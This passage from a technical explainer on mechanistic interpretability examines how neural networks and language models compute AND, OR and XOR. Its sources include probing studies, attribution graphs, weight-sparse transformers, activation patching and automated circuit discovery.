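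Changing the bias doesn't solve the problem. A bias of −1.5 would block every wheel signal on its own, but it would also block the ordinary car, whose signals add up to only 1. In general, let m be the weakest signal that should count as on and M the strongest signal that occurs. The threshold must be at least M, so that one input alone never passes, and below 2m, so that two weak inputs together do. Such a threshold exists only if M is less than 2m. Typical photographs, where every signal is 0 or 0.5, meet this condition, but a signal of 1 breaks it.

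A network could build a stricter gate by capping each signal first. For example, ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 0.5) equals a up to 0.5 and then stays at 0.5. With both inputs capped this way, neither could exceed the threshold of 0.8 alone. The caps take extra neurons, and training favours them only to the extent that strong lone signals in the training data cause errors.

### Logical formulas for single neurons

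Another way to handle graded activity is to choose a cutoff and treat everything above it as 1. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did this for the 512 neurons in the final convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 network for recognizing scenes. They counted a neuron as on only where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. They then searched for the logical formula that best matched those places, using images whose pixels people had labeled with 1,105 concepts such as "water" and "blue".

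The search starts with single concepts, adds more concepts using AND, OR and NOT, and keeps the ten best formulas at each step. Each formula is scored by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels where both the neuron and the formula are on, divided by the number where at least one of them is on, so a perfect match scores 1.

One neuron matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The best single label for another neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula raised this to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, including tennis courts and baseball fields but not football fields.

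Across all the neurons, the mean IoU rose 68 percent, from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, but the match is still loose. If a neuron and its formula covered the same number of pixels, an IoU of 0.099 would mean that only about 18 percent of the neuron's pixels fell within the formula. Mu and Andreas suggest that the unexplained activity could come from noise, neuron errors, or concepts missing from the labels. For instance, a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" appears to detect vertical rails, and the formula uses OR because the data had no label for them.

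Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 of them (69 percent) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 responded to at least some unrelated things. Only ten of the 88 meaningful neurons were described by formulas of the form "this AND NOT that".

Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron fired for "contradiction" mainly when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. Its formula had an IoU of 0.123. Another neuron's formula, roughly "the first sentence contains a noun" with a few exceptions, scored 0.586, yet they labeled the neuron's role unclear. The score is probably high because most sentences contain nouns, and a neuron that is on for most inputs will overlap heavily with any formula that is nearly always true.

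Later papers refined the method. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) scores formulas against activations between a chosen lower and upper limit, so weak responses can have a different formula from strong ones. The search by Mu and Andreas can miss the best formula because it discards all but ten candidates at every step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this by using upper bounds on how well a formula could score. For example, joining a concept to a formula with AND can never increase the formula's overlap with the neuron.

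Even the best possible formula describes only when a neuron is on, not how the network computes its activation. The neuron for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", for example, could be detecting white rapids directly rather than combining separate signals for water, river and blue. Mu and Andreas found that the formulas still have some predictive value. They used the formulas to choose words or image patches that changed a network's answer when pasted into an input.

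### Neurons for phrases

A language model could plausibly use an AND gate to recognize the phrase "social security", which means something different from its two words taken separately. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and "social" and "security" are separate tokens. Most current models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers, made of ordinary neurons, process the information at each token separately. So an attention layer has to bring information about "social" to the position of "security" before a neuron there can combine the two.

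In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such neurons in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. For 21 two-word phrases, they trained classifiers on the activations of a few neurons to tell each phrase from word pairs that shared only one of its words. They found many single neurons that could make this distinction almost perfectly.

This test covers the truth-table rows (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). The neurons did much worse on the remaining row, (0,0), which covers all text containing neither word. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" but also to "International Coven" and many other unrelated sequences. In a search through 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to pieces of German words beginning with "Schönhe". All the phrase neurons had higher recall than precision, meaning they were better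 at responding to the phrase than at staying inactive without it.

Several neurons together came much closer to AND. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" but otherwise respond to mostly different things. Each sometimes responds more strongly to unrelated text than to the phrase, but their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. The network trained on an OR of eight ANDs used a similar scheme. Phrases are well suited to sharing neurons because only one two-token phrase can end at any given token, so no two of these features are fully active at once.

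The evidence here comes from activations and one statistic about the weights. Neurons in early layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which a soft AND in superposition requires.

Gurnee and colleagues also found what looked like the inputs to an OR gate. Separate neurons responded to the names of different kinds of athletes, and only one was active for each name, so a later layer could compute "is an athlete" by combining them. When the researchers averaged each neuron's response to every token in the vocabulary, most of the neurons responded to anything connected with a sport, and the hockey neuron appeared to respond to Canada.

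### Conjunction and veto in a production language model

Neurons shared by several concepts are hard to label, so newer methods first replace them with units that are easier to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, attribution graphs, on an 18-layer language model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) then applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

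The method trains a substitute for the model's MLP layers, built from 30 million rarely active features. For a given prompt, the graph shows which active features raised or lowered which others, and how strongly those features affected the next word. Because the graph describes the substitute, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by changing the same features there. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

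One successful case was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group labeled "say a capital". Both lead to "say Austin". The claimed function is an AND with "Texas" and "say a capital" as inputs, and suppressing each side in turn gives the results that an AND would:

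| "Texas" | "Say a capital" | What the model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | Austin |
| weakened, by suppressing "Dallas" | on | capitals of other states |
| on | suppressed | words that aren't capitals |

Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, but weaker evidence that it computes a strict AND. That is partly because they suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original values rather than to 0, which can make an imperfect AND look perfect. For example, the made-up unit ReLU(a + b − 0.8) still outputs 0.2 when a is 1 and b is 0, but it outputs 0 when b is set to −1.

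Simple addition could also produce the pattern in the table, because a next word's probability depends on how its score compares with the scores of other words. Suppose "Texas" adds one point to both Austin and Houston, while "say a capital" adds one point to both Austin and Sacramento. Austin scores higher than both other cities only when both signals are present, even though no neuron applies a threshold to their sum. The graph includes a group of "say Austin" features, so some of the combining probably happens before the final scores are compared, but the outputs alone don't show how much. The model also uses shortcut reasoning that does not depend on the two-step route.

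The output also depends on how strong the signals are, whereas in an exact gate every input that counts as 1 would work equally well. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with features for places that are not US states, they sometimes had to inject the new features more strongly before the answer changed.

In the veto case, Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan's, inhibit them, so the model answers that he plays basketball. Michael Batkin's name is unfamiliar to the model, so the "can't answer" features stay on and the model declines to answer. This corresponds to "question AND NOT known name", the same function that g1 computes in the second XOR network. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model claimed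 that he plays chess.

The veto sometimes activates when it shouldn't, even without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model couldn't recall a correct title. The gate's input is closer to "the name is familiar" than to "the model has the answer", although both are usually true or false together.

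### Circuits in models with few connections

Attribution graphs use more readable substitutes for parts of an already trained model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead changed how models are trained in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, which they trained on Python code, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

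They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they used a pruning procedure to search for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it. A node here is a neuron, one of the channels inside an attention layer, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the running state that all the layers share. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To remove a node, they froze it at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with similar overall accuracy.

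One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works like this:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the token that opens the string. The "quote detector" is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The "quote type" neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head decides which earlier tokens to copy from. It compares a number at the current position, called the query, with a number at each earlier token, called the key. The quote detector supplies the key, so the head focuses on the opening mark.
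3. The head copies a third number, called the value, from the token it focuses on. The quote type neuron supplies this value.
4. At the current position, a positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value favours a single one.

The quote detector computes "double mark OR single mark". XOR would be equally accurate, since no opening token is both a double and a single mark. The attention head works more like an AND, because the quote type reaches the output only from a token where the detector is on.

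Freezing everything outside the circuit preserved performance on the task, while removing the circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged it. To test their claim that the query is a constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across all their training text, which raised the model's error by less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero did. The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges between its four main components and the rest of the network, so those components may also take part in other computations.

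A second circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. This requires checking whether at least two brackets are open, much as h2 in the two-neuron XOR network checks whether at least two inputs are on. The circuit does it with an average:

1. A detector switches on at every opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages the detector over all the tokens so far and treats the result as the nesting depth.
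3. A second attention head applies a soft threshold to this average, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

This averaging can misclassify lists. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two in ten has an average of 0.2, so both are classified correctly. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens has an average of 0.1, so it looks flat. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list can raise the list's average to 0.2, making it look nested.

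Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two errors, then found both in the model. A stray bracket in a comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and very long nested lists made it write only one. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These successful predictions are better evidence for the description of the circuit than its accuracy on ordinary lists, because a true nesting counter would handle ordinary lists equally well. The description is still simplified, since Gao and colleagues removed parts they considered redundant and rescaled others to compensate, and their account leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

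They also tested how close the circuits' signals were to 0 and 1 by replacing every node's output with one of two values, depending on which side of a cutoff it fell. The circuits could still do many of the tasks, but results varied widely. Allowing more nonzero weights made the circuits larger but their signals easier to reduce to two values. Some nodes clearly needed more than two values. One node in the bracket circuit has separate levels for being outside a list, inside one and inside two, much like h1 in the two-neuron XOR network.

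Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to connect these circuits to dense models by training sparse models together with a dense one, along with translators that convert activations between them. Lines of code that begin with "if", "while" or "except" end in a colon, and one channel in a sparse model is strongly negative throughout any such line. The channel behaves like an OR of the three keywords, with a large negative number meaning "on". The researchers took a line beginning with "return", changed this channel as if the line began with "while", and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker than in a similar experiment with quotation marks.

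A successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights rather than circuits. It tests a weight-sparse model of code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and a small Pythia model as another dense comparison. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. But a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect to build one that matches the most capable models.

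## Does finding a readable XOR mean that the model computes it for use?

Tracing a gate through a model's weights is slow, so researchers often start by testing whether a simple classifier can detect a property from the model's activations. In some language models, it can detect even XORs that seem useless. But the classifier's success shows only that the activations contain the information, and the rest of the model may not use it.

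### What a linear probe can read

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. They run the network on labeled inputs, record one layer's activations, and fit a weight for each activation plus a cutoff, without changing the network. Then they measure the probe's accuracy on inputs they didn't use for fitting.

A probe does the same arithmetic as a threshold unit, so it has the same limits. Suppose weighted sums of a layer's activations recover two features, a and b, as 0 or 1. A probe that adds the two sums can then read AND or OR, depending on its cutoff, even if the network never combines a and b, but no choice of weights and cutoff lets it read XOR from those sums. An accurate XOR probe is more informative than an accurate AND probe because it implies that some earlier layer combined the two features nonlinearly.

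This argument assumes that each reading stays close to one of two values. Suppose a and b instead mean "this quantity is above 0.5", and both quantities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then a AND b is true in one quarter of the square of possible values. No straight line separates that quarter from the rest of the square, so even AND can't be read exactly this way.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes representing features linearly from making them linearly accessible. A layer can represent features as a sum of directions without making them linearly accessible to a probe. A probe measures accessibility, which doesn't show whether a later layer reads the feature.

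### An XOR with no apparent use

The dispute over XOR began when Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that a language model that linearly represents two features may also represent their XOR, even without an obvious need for it. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, found this so implausible that he ran experiments to refute it, but in January 2024 he reported that the results supported Shah.

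Marks used true and false statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", together with their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each input had three features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He ran the inputs through LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, and recorded the layer 14 activations at the final full stop. He trained each probe on 80 percent of the data and tested it on the other 20 percent.

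The probe for "has Alice XOR has not" was nearly perfect. Predicting the next word doesn't seem to require this combination, which is true of Alice's plain statements and Bob's negated ones. Marks also subtracted each group's average activation from the negated and the plain statements, which prevents a linear probe from reading "has not" by itself. Probes could still read its XOR with "has Alice". He got similar results with the names at the end of the statements, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

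If a model represented the XOR of every combination of its features, the number of directions would grow exponentially with the number of features. Three features have four XORs (three pairs and one triple), and 20 features have more than a million. Shah thought models probably represent far fewer, because XORs of many features are rarely useful and are less likely to arise by accident. He also said he did not expect the pattern to hold for every pair of features.

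The test sets were small, and one reader found it suspicious that some probes in the control experiment scored well below 50 percent. Marks traced this to how he had split the data. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If four of the true ones and two of the false ones land in the training set, the probe may learn to associate "India" with truth, but three of the four India statements left for testing are false. This flaw can push a useless probe below chance, but it doesn't explain a nearly perfect one. As a check, Marks repeated the experiments with 10,000 inputs of a different kind.

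### The shuffled model

As a control, Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B within each parameter table. This destroyed what the model had learned but kept many statistical properties of its weights. Probes could still read "has Alice" and "has not", since a given word still enters the model as the same vector every time. The probe for their XOR was at most 75 percent accurate.

A probe can reach that figure without any XOR signal. A probe that reads OR agrees with XOR on every combination of a and b except (1,1). Marks's data had equal numbers of all four combinations, so such a probe is right three times out of four. No probe with access only to clean readings of a and b can do better, because a probe is a single threshold unit, which cannot compute XOR.

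The near-perfect score in the intact model therefore depends on its training, although random weights can make XOR readable in some networks. Hänni and colleagues proved that a readout can recover the AND of any two inputs from a wide enough layer with random weights, which makes XOR readable too. Another researcher's quick experiment with stacks of random ReLU layers suggests a reason the shuffled model differed. XOR was unreadable when each feature entered the network once, but it became readable when the input contained many copies of each feature. The shuffled model may not have carried enough copies of "Alice" and "not" to its final token.

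### Where the signal could come from

For inputs of 0 and 1, a XOR b equals a + b − 2ab, where the product ab is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The two-neuron XOR network uses this formula, with h1 as a + b and h2 as ab. If probes can read a and b, any extra signal that tracks ab is enough to make XOR readable. The proposed explanations differ on where that signal comes from.

A readable XOR could be an accident of high-dimensional activations, since a model with thousands of neurons applies many nonlinear functions to mixtures of its features. The shuffled model counts against the simple version of this explanation, because it has just as many neurons.

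A second proposal is that features the model computes at the same time interfere with each other. An attention head divides its attention into shares that add up to 1, so attending to one token leaves less for the others. Suppose one head copies the "Alice" signal, a, at a strength of 0.5 when "not" is absent (b = 0) and 0.4 when it is present (b = 1). Its output is 0.5a − 0.1ab. If another head copies a at full strength, a probe can take half of that head's output, subtract the first head's output and multiply by 10. The result is exactly ab, even though the model has no use for it.

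If interference produces the XOR signal, the signal should be faint, and Marks's data fit this. He ranked the directions in activation space by how much the activations varied along them. "Has not" appeared in the first direction and "has Alice" in the third, while their XOR became visible only after the fifth. The control is harder to interpret here because attention heads in the shuffled model also divide their attention, so some interference should remain, though perhaps too little to detect.

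Marks favored the explanation that the probes read features that the model uses and that correlate with the XOR. A model might compute "first name Michael AND last name Jordan" to recognize the basketball player, and a probe could use that signal to read the XOR of the two names. No such feature is apparent for "Alice" and "not", but many useful features could each correlate slightly with the XOR, and a probe could add them up. This fits the control, since a shuffled model computes nothing useful. Marks still found the probes' high accuracy awkward for this explanation, because it would require either many such features or a few with very little noise.

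The remaining possibility is that models routinely compute many combinations, as Shah's argument suggests. If a layer has separate directions for a, b and x = a XOR b, a weighted sum can produce any Boolean function of a and b. AND, for example, is (a + b − x)/2. Later layers could use whichever function the text requires. Shah pointed to prompts that make a claim and then answer "yes" or "no", where the correctness of the answer depends on an XOR of the answer and the claim's truth. Early layers might compute such combinations before the model has worked out which ones it needs. This explanation also fits the control, but it doesn't explain "has Alice XOR is true" very well, since a model can't judge a statement's truth in its earliest layers.

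Shuffling removes every learned computation at once, so it cannot distinguish the effect of useful correlated features from that of routine combination. Results from other models also cast doubt on how common the effect is. One researcher put the same "Alice" and "Bob" labels on Amazon reviews and tested an internal model. The probes scored above 90 percent on each feature but at most 75 percent on their XOR, depending on the layer. A probe that reads "Alice" perfectly and the review's sentiment with 90 percent accuracy would score 70 percent on XOR just by reading OR, so 75 percent is evidence of little more than a weak XOR signal. Another group tested Pythia-70m, a much smaller open model, and beat 75 percent only in its last layer at one point in training. Both reports were informal, and the first researcher called the result low-confidence.

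### Probes trained where one feature never varies

Readable XORs could make probes fail even if the model never uses them. Suppose someone trains a probe for a on data where b is always 0. On that data, a and a XOR b are identical, so the probe could learn either one. Newgas summarizes Marks's worry that when b becomes 1, the two features have opposite values, and a probe that learned the XOR fails.

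In practice a probe would learn a mixture of the a and XOR directions. Suppose the reading is +1 or −1 along the a direction and +r or −r along the XOR direction, and the probe weights each direction by how far it separates the two classes. On the training data, where b is 0, the two readings have the same sign, so a positive example scores 1 + r². When b is 1, the XOR reading changes sign and the score drops to 1 − r².

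| Strength of the XOR direction (r) | Score when b = 0 | Score when b = 1 | Result when b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | correct, with a smaller margin |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | no better than guessing |
| 2 | 5 | −3 | wrong every time |

Marks pointed out that if XORs were as strong as basic features, probes would break whenever any background feature changed, and they often don't. For example, a truth probe he trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's. Shah replied that basic features are more salient, meaning that activations vary more along their directions. This is the case where r is below 1. Marks agreed that this would help, but asked why basic features should be more salient and noted that some damage remains even then.

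Newgas offers a reason based on the dense circuit that makes every two-input function readable. Reading v1 takes weights of 4, 8/3, −4 and −8/3 on the average outputs of classes A, B1, B2 and C, while reading XOR takes weights of 0, 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3. With 1,000 neurons divided among the classes as before, the squared weights for XOR sum to about 12 times those for v1. Probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, which favors v1. Newgas adds that penalizing the weights' absolute values rather than their squares can reverse this preference for some mixtures of neurons.

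### Truth and negation

Negation is a case where the XOR has an obvious use. A sentence is true if the claim inside it is true or it contains "not", but not both. "Paris is not in Australia" is true because it negates a false claim.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found two directions related to truth in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. A general truth direction separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. A polarity-sensitive direction points from false to true for plain sentences and from true to false for negated ones, so it tracks whether the claim would be true without the "not". A probe trained only on plain sentences learns a mixture of the two, as in the calculation above.

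Later measurements closely match that calculation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain sentences at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false sentence scores higher than every true one. The probes were almost perfect on plain sentences from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0.

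At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10 percent. Their ratio, which corresponds to r², is about 3.8, so the formula predicts inversion. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two shares were about equal. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the probes worked on both kinds of sentence.

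*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found the same inversion in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to plain sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on plain sentences but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated sentences.

We would expect this order, with the truth of the claim first and the truth of the sentence later, if the model XORs the claim's truth with the presence of "not". The order is suggestive, but the evidence for it comes from probes alone. Probes also can't identify which feature the model derives from the others. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found three orthogonal directions in Llama-2, for the truth of the sentence, the truth of the unnegated claim, and the presence of negation. XORing any two of these features gives the third, up to a swap of 0 and 1.

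### What an intervention would have to show

To show that a model uses an XOR, researchers have to change the XOR signal and observe a change in behavior that the XOR explains. Reading the XOR with a probe is not enough. Changing the two-neuron network's output to h1 − h2 makes it compute OR, but a probe with weights (1, −2) still reads XOR perfectly from the hidden layer.

Suppose someone tests the OR version by pushing the hidden activations along the probe's direction, adding 0.1 to h1 and subtracting 0.2 from h2. The output rises by 0.3, but only because the probe's weights overlap with those the network uses for OR, so the rise doesn't prove that the network uses XOR.

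A better test adds 1 to both h1 and h2 on an input with exactly one 1. This changes the hidden activations from (1, 0) to (2, 1), so the XOR reading falls from 1 to 0 while the OR reading stays at 1. The XOR version's output also falls to 0, while the OR version's output doesn't change. The network produces the same new activations by itself on the input (1, 1). Schouten and Bloem draw the same distinction for language models, where the direction that best separates two classes need not be the direction in which to move an activation from one class to the other.

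A convincing test in a language model would change the XOR reading without changing the readings of a and b, and would compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions. "Has Alice XOR has not" is also difficult to test because nobody has proposed a behavior that should depend on it, so any effect on the output would be hard to interpret.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) ran such tests on a four-layer transformer and a four-layer Mamba model, which processes sequences without attention. Both were trained to compute parity, the many-input form of XOR, and probes read parity from both with more than 99 percent accuracy. Removing the probe's direction lowered performance by about 32 percent in the transformer and 19 percent in the Mamba model, far more than removing any of 200 control directions. This is good evidence that these models use the direction, though parity was their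 whole task. Removing the direction did not erase parity from the activations, so it was not the whole representation.

In other models, readable features mattered little. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found many readable variables in a model that solves Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles, but removing their directions had either a weak effect or about the same effect as removing random directions. The layer also matters. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found places in the final layers where probes could easily read the count, although attention no longer seems to pass it on from there. The same kinds of places drove the answer in early layers, even though probes read the count poorly there.

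*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into sparse features and compared those aligned with a truth probe with those that most affect the model's "True" or "False" answer. Removing features found only in the first group changed the probe's reading by 24 percent, while removing features found in both groups changed it by 5 percent. But removing the shared features flipped far more answers, about 8 percent in one set of 840 statements. Choosing features only by their effect on the probe would therefore have picked out the wrong ones.

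A failed intervention doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the feature, either. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that small models still worked without the directions from which probes read nesting depth and distance. More targeted changes inside the attention layer showed that those directions help determine which tokens the models attend to.

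A steering test can also fail because of the probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested this on people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had already found a direction that changes the model's answers. Probes trained without a penalty on large weights could still fail to steer the model. An XOR probe may be especially prone to this problem, since reading a faint signal takes large weights. If pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction has no effect, the model may not use the XOR, or the probe may have found a direction that is useful for reading the XOR but poor for changing it.

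## How do interventions tell an AND from an OR?

The effect of changing one component's activation depends on how its signal combines with others. When both inputs of an AND gate are on, switching off either one changes the output. An OR gate's output stays at 1 until both inputs are off, so a test that switches off only one input at a time doesn't detect either. Starting with both inputs off and switching on only one at a time detects each input of the OR gate but neither input of the AND gate. Researchers can use this difference to tell the two gates apart inside a language model, although the labels depend partly on how they set up the experiment.

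### Patching in two directions

Patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an internal activation with the one the network produced on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". To find the components that handle the landmark, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation patched in and checks how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". This tests only what differs between the two prompts. Both are English sentences about a location, so a component that deals only with grammar has much the same activation on both, and patching it has little effect.

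The clean input is the prompt that produces the behavior under study, and the corrupted input is the one that doesn't. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether a component is necessary for the behavior. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore it.

Suppose the clean inputs to a gate are (1,1) and the corrupted inputs are (0,0). The gate's output after patching neither input, one input or both is:

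| Gate | Noising: neither, one, both | Denoising: neither, one, both |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| OR | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| XOR | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| a + b | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 |

Noising one input of the OR gate has no effect because the other input still has its clean value of 1. Denoising one input of the AND gate has no effect because the other still has its corrupted value of 0. With the plain sum, noising or denoising one input changes the output by 1, so both methods find both inputs.

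When the clean and corrupted runs of an XOR gate use (1,1) and (0,0), patching one input flips the output, but patching both leaves it at 0. Both runs output 0 before patching, so there is no difference in behavior to explain. Researchers normally choose runs with different outputs, but for XOR any two such runs differ in exactly one input. If the clean run uses (1,0) and the corrupted run uses (0,0), patching a flips the output, while patching b replaces a 0 with a 0. Researchers need another pair of runs to find b.

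The hidden neurons of the two-neuron XOR network show a similar cancellation. On (1,1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so y = h1 − 2·h2 is 0. On (0,0), both neurons and the output are 0. Noising h1 alone on (1,1) with its (0,0) value gives y = −2, and noising h2 alone gives y = 2, but noising both gives 0 again because the two effects cancel. With (1,0) as the clean input and (0,0) as the corrupted one, h2 is 0 in both runs, so patching would make it look irrelevant, even though the network needs it to get (1,1) right.

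### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a whole circuit, researchers patch or average out everything outside it and measure how well the rest performs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) did this for GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task was to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after words like "John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The paper described a circuit of 26 attention heads that detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and uses heads called Name Movers to copy the remaining name to the output.

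Wang and colleagues found that the whole model scored the correct name an average of 3.56 higher than the repeated one. They then ran the circuit alone, replacing the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The difference changed by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance. This comparison measures the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the model's behavior without the rest of the network.

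A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and joins their results with an OR. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful, although the model uses both. They therefore introduced completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to still behave alike when researchers remove the same components from both. A proposed circuit that contains only one of the two copies fails this test, because removing that copy leaves the circuit with nothing while the model still succeeds by using the other.

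Their real circuit passed the easier versions of this test. Removing random sets of heads, or all heads of one type, affected the circuit and the model similarly. But when they searched step by step for the sets whose removal would make the two differ most, the difference reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original score. A simpler circuit left out several heads known to affect the answer. It came within 0.1 of the model's score, so it looked more faithful than the full circuit, but it failed the completeness test more easily.

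XOR also poses a problem for measuring faithfulness. If the clean input is (1,1) and the corrupted input is (0,0), an empty circuit is perfectly faithful because the output is still 0 when everything is patched. Adding only one of the two inputs to the circuit changes the output to 1, which is wrong.

### Search methods that miss OR inputs

Researchers use automated searches to find circuits in large models. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced one, ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards, testing each connection, or edge, between two components. If patching an edge with its corrupted value changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently.

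Conmy and colleagues tested this search on a tiny transformer with an OR gate built in. Two attention heads, x and y, each output 1, and the MLP layer computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). This formula gives 0 when both heads are off and 1 otherwise. The corrupted value of each head was 0, and ACDC proceeded as follows:

1. With both heads on, the output is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1.
2. Switching off one head gives 1 − ReLU(0) = 1. Nothing has changed, so ACDC deletes that edge.
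3. Switching off the remaining head gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. The output has changed, so ACDC keeps this edge.

ACDC therefore finds only one of the two inputs, and the search order determines which. A method that learns which parts to keep, and is penalized for each one it keeps, also found only one input, along with some unnecessary parts. A third method, which estimates importance from gradients, found neither input because both gradients are zero. With both heads on, the ReLU's input is −1, far enough below zero that a slight change to either head has no effect.

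Conmy and colleagues thought this problem had many easy fixes and was a lower priority than explaining real language models. All three searches used noising, and Heimersheim and Nanda later explained how the choice between noising and denoising affects the results for both gates. In their example of an AND, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and favors "Prize". Noising finds the words, the head and the neuron, since the prediction depends on all of them, but denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron.

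A denoising experiment can succeed even when the restored neuron does only part of the computation. The neuron's clean activation was computed from clean versions of everything before it, so restoring that activation also restores the results of the earlier steps. The experiment can therefore bypass most of a circuit.

### Labeling the gates in GPT-2 small

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned the two blind spots into a method for labeling gates. They call a component that reads from others a receiver, and the components it reads from senders. Their scheme has three kinds of gate, defined by when the receiver affects the output:

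- In an AND gate, the receiver has its effect only if every sender is present.
- In an OR gate, it has its full effect if at least one sender is present.
- In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes separately, so removing one reduces the effect.

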